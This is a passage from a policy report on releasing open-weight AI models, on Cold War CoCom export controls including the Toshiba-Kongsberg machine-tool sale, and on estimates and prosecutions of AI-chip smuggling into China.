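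So further training added 57.2 percentage points and the filtering then removed 9.5, which left the July assessment out of date within three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. Another company with enough chips and skill could, in principle, have downloaded Kimi K3 and improved it by a similar amount. This supports Toh and Jain's argument that a safety test of a published model is weak evidence about the versions other people make from it.

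Filtering can work better when it starts earlier and covers a narrower subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from all of a small model's training data. The model remained poor at the subject even after further training on up to 300 million tokens about it, though it could still use such information if a user supplied it. Text useful for hacking is harder to isolate, because finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as fixing it.

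Moonshot's filtering also made little difference to what attackers can download. DeepSeek reports that its V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

### What an American ban would reach

An American law against publishing weights would bind Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection, but not the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo is 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withdrawing Ergo would deny a foreign attacker nothing, because a better Chinese model is already available. A ban would matter more if an American company planned to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones.

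The US government can also discourage Americans from using Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, though Brand and Lambert say it is unclear whether the restriction covers American models trained on DeepSeek's answers. Congress could bar American websites and cloud companies from hosting Chinese weights. That would inconvenience ordinary businesses, but an attacker could still download the files from a server abroad.

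### China's draft export controls

Rules that China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 might eventually let the government stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. The draft lists 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

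The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to another AsiaOne article, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Brand and Lambert describe this as automatic approval and think the alarm about the draft was overblown. They add that its main purpose may be to prevent sales of Chinese AI start-ups to Western companies.

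Even an automatic approval gives officials a procedure they could later make stricter. The limits on hacking tools might also conflict with the lenient treatment of open models. Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as a general assistant, but it is also very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For now, the government has strong reasons to favour openness. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). State media present open release as help for poorer countries, and it also gives China influence over the technology those countries use.

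### What openness is worth

Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings, which they can't do through an ordinary API. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending private data to its developer. A business can also keep using the version it has tested, because the developer can't change or withdraw it.

Open models are usually cheaper as well. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. But GLM-5.2 came out four months later and AI prices fall quickly, so openness explains only part of the difference.

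Most countries have no realistic way to train a frontier model. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Countries that cannot train their own model can adapt an open one. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites Singapore's model for South-East Asian languages, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting an open model makes a country less dependent on access that Washington can withdraw. But Woodward and Rogoyski find that relying on open weights is more politically exposed than commonly assumed, and the procurement order on DeepSeek shows how governments can make a Chinese model difficult to use.

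Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

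Releasing weights openly has large benefits for most models, mainly from ordinary uses that need no dangerous capability. The case against release is strongest for a few capabilities that could cause great harm before anyone can prepare, because the publisher cannot undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

### Whether restrictions push users elsewhere

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a well-governed alternative drives people towards models and suppliers that nobody supervises. He cites chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This evidence is weak because smuggling concerns hardware and the survey concerns company rules about public chatbots, so neither shows what people do when a government stops a company from publishing weights.

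The market for resold access to Claude in China is better evidence, because Anthropic's ban pushed many ordinary users towards unofficial resellers. The growth of foreign encryption products in the 1990s supports the same conclusion.

Whether a restriction still works when users switch to other models depends on how capable those models are. If the United States alone banned publishing model weights, users could switch to stronger Chinese models, and American companies would have less influence over safety practices. If every leading publisher held back a dangerous model, users could switch only to a weaker one, so the restriction would still work. Gomes's argument therefore mostly holds for a ban in one country, but it is much weaker against a limit that both American and Chinese companies observe.

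One proposal is to build controls into chips so that they can verify what they are running. This might one day make open release safer, but it would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and it could give governments a powerful tool for surveillance.

### Delay, thresholds and partial release

Moonshot's stated policy effectively delays the release of dangerous capabilities. Maier reports that the company does not want its published models to be better at hacking than anything already available, and that it says Kimi K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models released at least three months earlier. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because Moonshot used its own test. The policy gives defenders some time to use the stronger closed models to repair flaws, and a company that is already behind gives up very little by following it. However, the delay lasts only until the least patient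 developer publishes a comparable model. The policy also sets no upper limit on how dangerous a published model can be, because the permitted level rises as closed models improve.

A capability threshold would set such a limit. Toh and Jain propose three levels of access, with open weights for modest models used in education, identity checks for more capable ones, and no public download for frontier models. They would have national AI safety institutes or a similar independent body assign the levels. Their top level is too broad if it stops the release of every very capable model, including those that add little to any serious danger. A better threshold would cover specific abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons. Testers would measure these abilities after trying to remove the model's safeguards and retrain it. Testing could not anticipate every later improvement, as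 Kimi K3.1 Pro shows, so the threshold would need a margin for error.

Partial release keeps some of the benefits of open release for models above the threshold. A developer could publish a smaller or filtered version and let vetted researchers study the full model on its own servers. Sending researchers the files is riskier. Meta did this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week. A restrictive licence offers even less protection, because criminals will ignore it.

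For most models, publishing the weights after independent testing is the best choice. For models with strong hacking ability, delaying release by several months is useful if defenders get the model first. Models that cross a biological-weapons threshold should stay closed until there is good evidence that release is safe. These limits would work only if both the United States and China applied them. China could do so by excluding the few most dangerous models from its automatic approval.

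## What Cold War export controls achieved

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to try to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Their effort is the longest test so far of whether supplier countries acting together can hold back a rival power.

### How CoCom worked

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries set up the committee in November 1949, and it began work in Paris two months later. Most other NATO members and Japan had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the membership to 17. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out to protect their neutrality. They made some of the same products as the members and cooperated informally, though not always predictably.

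No treaty bound the members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), reports that they probably never had even a written agreement. They promised to follow decisions that all of them had approved, and each enforced those decisions under its own law. Secrecy suited governments that did not want to defend an embargo in parliament. Washington's early influence came largely from aid. In 1949 it gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion, when the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion.

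CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Members agreed not to sell some of the goods on it, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch how buyers used the rest.

A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception, which needed unanimous consent. In 1977 the members received 1,087 requests and refused only 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States, which demanded the strictest embargo, made about half the requests.

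### Estimates of its effect

Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) cite his estimate in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (*Texas National Security Review*). Mountain was judging his own department's work, and his figure measures the whole lead, including any part that controls did not produce.

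The Defense Department later used documents from a source inside the KGB to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If the lead shrank at a steady rate, it would have been about nine years in 1978, far above Mountain's highest figure. Electronics is a broader field than microelectronics, which may explain some of the difference. But the department's own estimates differ too much for anyone to work out from them how much of the lead the embargo caused.

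The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet technology imports, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, by helping to delay it. His caution seems right, since nobody can observe how the Soviet military would have developed without the embargo.

A National Academy of Sciences panel was more sceptical in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the panel's draft report found the controls had not significantly improved American security. The panel included a former defence secretary and a former director of the National Security Agency. It thought strict American controls could help only where no other country had the technology, and such cases were becoming rarer. It wanted the United States to relax its rules to match those of its allies, so its criticism applies mainly to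 the extra American restrictions.

The Pentagon estimated that free access to the controlled technology would have cut Soviet military costs by $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. The American figures are 14.6 times the Soviet ones at both ends of the range, so the Pentagon seems to have calculated them by multiplying the Soviet savings by a fixed number. The panel questioned the estimates, and the Pentagon declined to provide the data behind them.

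The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against the controls as indirect evidence that they worked. The lobbying suggests that the controls hurt the Soviet Union but doesn't show how much.

### Computers and the decision to copy IBM

Computers are the closest Cold War equivalent to AI chips, and the embargo on them was never complete. They made up more than half the value of approved exceptions to export controls in every year from 1974 to 1977. Refusing a licence could also send the sale to a supplier in another country. In July 1978 President Carter denied the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

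Soviet agencies also used dummy companies, false declarations and shipments through third countries. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* mentions two large cases. Between 1977 and 1980 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, used front companies to send American chipmaking equipment to the Eastern bloc. In 1983 smugglers sent parts of American VAX computers through South Africa to Europe, where West German and Swedish customs officers seized much of the equipment.

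Soviet buyers often competed for the same Western computers. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer, and ministries asked several intelligence services for identical models. Scarce computers therefore did not always go where the state most needed them.

The Soviet Union also made its own computers, including good original designs, notably the BESM-6 of the late 1960s, but it had many incompatible machines and little software. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, a family of large and small computers that could run the same programs, mainly so that Soviet users could run IBM's software instead of writing their own. IBM had announced the family in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began producing its version in about 1972.

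The decision gave Soviet users a common standard, but it also left them following IBM, which had announced its next family, System/370, by 1970. If each copy takes eight years, a country that only copies will always be about eight years behind. The historian Chris Miller similarly argues that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western chip plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

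Export controls did not stop the Soviet Union from copying IBM's computers, because IBM's published manuals described how the machines behaved from a programmer's point of view. The controls did make it harder to get good components and the equipment to make them. If that added a year to each copy, the Soviet Union stayed a year further behind for as long as it kept copying. The decision to copy IBM probably made the embargo more effective, because a country that designed its own machines would have depended less on getting the latest foreign model.

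### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

CoCom's best-known failure involved machine tools. In autumn 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines, and Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba (Wicken 1988, *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*). According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

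Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of export officials, so a larger trading house, C. Itoh, took over. The Soviet side insisted on electronic controls from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. By April 1981 the Soviet side had agreed to buy four machines from Toshiba Machine for about $17 million and the controls from Kongsberg for about $2 million. Each machine was two storeys high and could move along nine axes at once, so it could cut the complex curves of a ship's propeller.

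CoCom allowed only two axes, so both companies told their governments that they were exporting two-axis equipment. Toshiba Machine stated in its papers that the equipment was for improving Leningrad's electricity supply. Customs officers in Japan and Norway relied on such papers because they had no practical way to inspect the machines. The equipment reached Leningrad's Baltic shipyard in 1983 and early 1984, and engineers from both companies went there to install it and train the staff. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes a second sale, in April 1983, of four five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

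In December 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had lost his job as Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, wrote to CoCom about the sale. Japan opened a full investigation only after the US defence secretary contacted his Japanese counterpart. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Toshiba's own inquiry found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly approved the sale. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974. Kongsberg's computer division was close to bankruptcy, and many European engineers regarded CoCom's rules as protection for American industry.

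### Whether it made Soviet submarines quieter

Some American politicians said the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to a twentieth of its earlier level, and that new ways of detecting the submarines would cost $30 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, US government sources noted that the submarines became "silent" only after the sale.

But Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers thought that many small improvements had halved the noise every three years. At that rate a twentyfold reduction takes about 13 years (3 × log₂ 20), so the Soviet navy could have achieved it between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s without the Toshiba machines. Oscar and Typhoon, two of the quieter new classes, had also entered service by 1983, too early for the machines to have cut their original propellers.

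Propellers are only one source of noise. Wicken's evidence suggests that machinery was the largest source on nuclear submarines, and the Soviet navy was improving its engines, hulls and coatings at the same time. The US navy secretary, John Lehman, instead put much of the blame on John Walker, a navy warrant officer who had spied for the Soviet Union for 17 years and revealed how the Americans tracked its submarines.

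Soviet engineers probably already knew what shape a quiet propeller should have, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American yards still often did. The machines sped up production, which mattered to a navy with about 300 submarines. The sale therefore probably helped the Soviet navy fit quiet propellers to more submarines sooner, but it was not the main reason Soviet submarines became quieter.

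### Growing lists, leaks and quarrels with allies

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for controls on China: lists of controlled items grow, controlled technology leaks, and allies quarrel over the controls. A count of the items CoCom embargoed only partly supports the first lesson.

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
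| July 1958 | 118 |
| September 1969 | 156 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list more than tripled by the middle of the Korean War, then shrank as tensions eased and European members pressed for more trade. The count is a crude measure, because a single entry can cover a whole technology. In the late 1970s American officials began to shift their controls from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, a much broader category. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they pressed the allies to restrict even common personal computers. Lists therefore seem to grow mainly in a crisis, and allies can later shorten them. Similarly, the United States widened its current chip controls in 2023 and 2024, then relaxed them in August 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell China a chip the government had blocked in April.

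The evidence for leaks is much stronger. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. CoCom's members also approved thousands of exceptions during the 1970s. One may have allowed an American company to sell grinding machines that helped make Soviet missiles more accurate.

The worst quarrel among the allies concerned goods that CoCom did not embargo. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States restricted exports of equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, then extended the restrictions to European companies using American technology. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and the United States lifted the sanctions in November 1982. The dispute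 supports Lind and Mastanduno's advice to keep controls narrow, but it is weaker evidence on whether narrow controls also divide allies. In the late 1970s West German and French officials complained about American delays and inconsistency, yet most still considered CoCom useful.

### Why the Soviet Union fell behind

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union's difficulty in absorbing imported technology held it back more than CoCom's export controls did. Installing new equipment put Soviet managers at risk of missing their output quotas. Factories also had few direct links with suppliers in other industries who could help them adapt the equipment. Hanson found that the chemical industry still depended on Western companies after importing much of their equipment. At one plant, managers made a British supplier expand an instruction to open a valve, adding that it should be turned three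 times anticlockwise with both hands.

The chemical industry is good evidence for their view because Soviet factories struggled with equipment they had managed to import. The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* similarly suggests that differences between national research systems may now do more than export restrictions to keep the United States ahead.

The argument is weaker for the Soviet military, which was CoCom's main target. It had priority for money and engineers and was reasonably good at innovation. If acquisitions halved the American lead in microelectronics, Soviet industry must have absorbed a good deal of that technology. East Germany also gained substantially from stolen research, even though it too had a planned economy.

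An embargo can make foreign technology harder to absorb, because smuggled machines usually come without training, spare parts or a repair contract. Toshiba Machine, by contrast, promised five years of service and parts with the machines it sold illegally. The controls may therefore have caused some of what looks like Soviet inefficiency.

The main reply to CoCom's critics is that controls raised Soviet costs and bought time even when they failed to keep goods out. Galeev and Sastry describe enforcement as CoCom's weak point but still think CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". The Jamestown Foundation (2023) says export controls played a critical role in winning the Cold War, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The Soviet Union would probably have trailed in computing anyway. The embargo probably widened the gap, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

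### What it cost exporters

William Finan, an economic consultant, estimated for the National Academy of Sciences panel that the controls cost the American economy 188,000 jobs and $9.3 billion in 1985, or $17.1 billion including the effects on other businesses. The controls also reduced American sales to friendly countries. European manufacturers needed American permission to re-export controlled American goods, so some switched to suppliers elsewhere. The Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China* overlooks these sales when it argues that the controls cost the United States little because the Soviet market was small.

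The $9.3 billion figure covers only direct, short-term losses and excludes any lasting damage to American companies. But the Congressional Research Service (2000) notes that lost sales usually overstate the harm to the economy as a whole, in part because workers and factories can make other things. The evidence was also thin. In one calculation, the National Academies applied an effect of 7 to 12 per cent on exports of analytic instruments to $30 billion of licensed sales of all kinds, which gives $2.1 billion to $3.6 billion. Richard Perle, who oversaw export controls at the Pentagon, objected that the panel included executives from companies with a financial interest in weaker controls.

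If the Pentagon's $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion was an annual saving, the controls roughly paid for themselves by these estimates, but neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question.

Export controls that only one country applied could do lasting damage to one of its own companies. Caterpillar, an American maker of heavy machinery, lost a contract worth about $100 million because of the pipeline sanctions. According to the Multinational Monitor (1987), its share of the Soviet market fell from 85 per cent in 1978 to about 15 per cent in 1984. Its Japanese competitor Komatsu took most of the lost business, so the Soviet Union still got its machines.

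### What carries over to AI chips

Controls on AI chips have two advantages over CoCom's controls. A Soviet buyer who could not get an American computer might try France, Britain or Japan. But one company now dominates production of the most advanced AI chips, and another is the only maker of the machines needed to print them.

Eight milling machines were enough to help a whole navy and could stay useful for decades, but a frontier AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips and has to keep replacing them because they go out of date quickly. Smugglers therefore have to succeed repeatedly and on a large scale. If chips doubled in performance every two years, a buyer who always got them three years late would have about 35 per cent of the leader's performance from the same number of chips.

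China is much better at absorbing technology than the Soviet Union was. It supplies about 80 per cent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and a similar share of exported solar cells, and its engineers have made advanced chips with older machines. Lind and Mastanduno think controls may even speed up Chinese innovation, and CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* argues that chip restrictions have already accelerated China's efforts to build its own industry. But China was subsidising its chipmakers well before the 2022 controls, and a shortage of computing power still forced Moonshot to stop accepting new subscribers in 2026. Controls may slow Chinese AI now but strengthen Chinese chipmaking later, so they are most useful if the next few years of AI development matter more than the decade after.

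Trade is the other large difference. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. No committee now sets rules for all the suppliers at once, so the United States negotiates with each government separately. Chinese companies have used the time between American and allied announcements to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines.

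The Jamestown Foundation wants a new CoCom to solve this problem. Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal body because it would force countries to choose sides, and some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. A narrower agreement among the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines seems more realistic. If those countries introduced new restrictions on the same day, Chinese companies would have less time to stockpile.

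## Smuggled AI chips

Chinese buyers now get smuggled AI chips through front companies and false papers, much as Soviet shipyards got embargoed machine tools. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China. How much this matters depends on how many chips China can buy legally or make itself.

### What Nvidia may sell to China

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted exports of AI chips by performance, and Nvidia has designed new chips to fit under each limit. The first rule covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its banned chips but had slower connections. The department banned those in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary,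 the H200, but enough fast memory to run finished models well. The department stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Since January 2026, the department has considered licences for the H200 case by case, with volume caps, customer checks and testing in the United States. Nvidia may also sell two weaker chips, the L20 and L2, but not its newer Blackwell chips.

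The H200 licences have led to fewer sales than expected. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited reports suggesting that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had arrived by November.

### From first buyer to end user

Nvidia sells chips to companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, which build them into servers. Smuggling usually starts with the server makers' customers.

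| Stage | What happens | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A little-known company, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers and says it will use them itself | An order far larger than its business or its electricity supply |
| Delivery | The servers reach a warehouse or data centre in a country where the sale is legal | An inspection |
| Reshipment | A logistics firm repacks the servers and sends them on under a false description | Customs checks, or a worker who talks |
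| Payment | The money comes from China or Hong Kong instead of the stated buyer | Bank records |
| Resale | Brokers in China find customers, which Chinese law allows | Online advertisements |
| Use | A developer or cloud company runs the chips | Very little, unless the chips report where they are |

In a December 2025 case, prosecutors said warehouse workers had relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name, SANDKYAN, and described them as adapters. Resale in China is much more open. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports 132 listings for controlled chips from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces.

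The end users are harder to identify. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would probably remove the technical signs that it had used them. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot AI renting banned servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

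### Epoch AI's two models

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of smuggled chips with two models. One counts chips that leave legitimate trade, and the other counts chips on sale in China. Both results are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total arithmetic speed.

The diversion model starts with cases that prosecutors or journalists described in 2024 and 2025. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 per cent of that. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumptions are that 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate and that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure that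 draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. If three-quarters of the alleged Super Micro chips, half of the disputed Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the total would be 191,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 after the 80 per cent adjustment.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
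|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.53 million |
| 25 per cent | 612,000 |
| 80 per cent | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model has a median of about 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about detection alone could explain nearly all of that range.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers during the H20 ban of 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months. It adds about a fifth for chips that end users import without a broker. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

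Epoch AI averages the two models' simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's compute and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

The two models agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent, because they share several cases and rely heavily on the same investigative journalism. If that reporting is exaggerated, both estimates will be too high, and averaging them won't correct the error. The lower bound of 290,000 therefore seems too high, since the diversion model allowed for a figure as low as 180,000. The median is still a reasonable best guess.

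Smuggling also seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 to 480,000 for 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, but many of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster.

### Why the estimates of China's share differ

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6 per cent of its capacity to run models. The share is lower for running models because China could still buy the H20, which runs models better than its arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled share is much larger, mainly because it includes 2025.

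*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total covers every source of compute, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
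| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The smuggled share in these figures is half of Epoch AI's, mostly because Epoch AI leaves out chips abroad (the last row). Without those chips, ChinaTalk's smuggled share rises to 25 per cent. Replacing its smuggled figure of 452,000 with Epoch AI's 660,000 then raises the share to 33 per cent, so the two sources largely agree about the chips inside China.

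A second ChinaTalk article also estimated a total of about 2.8 million, based on the computing that Chinese models need. This supports the total but is little evidence of how much of it smugglers supplied. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced a single case, involving Super Micro.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them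 to China.

The defendants allegedly deceived Super Micro's auditors by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

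Sun's plea leaves little doubt that a smuggling scheme existed, but no court has found that Liaw took part or that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of servers, shipped between late April and mid-May 2025, reached China. They also say that most of the servers the defendants had the company order went there. Grunewald, relying on press reports, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had a few hundred.

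Checks on buyers worked better in another case. Prosecutors charged three people in March with trying to buy 750 servers for about $170 million through Thai companies. The purchases fell through, and The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted law enforcement. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia responded that its checks work well. They stopped these buyers, but the larger scheme allegedly had help from inside the server maker, which is much harder for a chip designer to detect.

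### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also sent some of the servers to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia made it an official partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The two departments mentioned no charges in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 (Department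 of Justice, 2026).

The main evidence against Megaspeed is a gap between what it imported and what Nvidia could find. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but it did not give a count. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia should be able to settle the dispute easily by publishing its count.

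Megaspeed's imports continued after Nvidia decided to stop selling. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes later shipments that Bloomberg found. A chip designer's refusal to sell may not be enough if a buyer can get servers from other companies.

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that Gigabyte made a server rack found there. Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). The server's presence in Shanghai is therefore strong evidence that somebody diverted the equipment, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed did.

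"Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little direct evidence there is of the total.

Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. He changed his position on 1 December in an 11-hour interview with House committees, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He still did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted any chips. Asked why Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off, he said it had seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes (Mollman,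 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The government may share the blame. Nvidia says the Commerce Department never put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia a formal letter requiring a licence to sell to Megaspeed. If officials had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, such a letter could have stopped the sales months earlier. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

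### More inspectors

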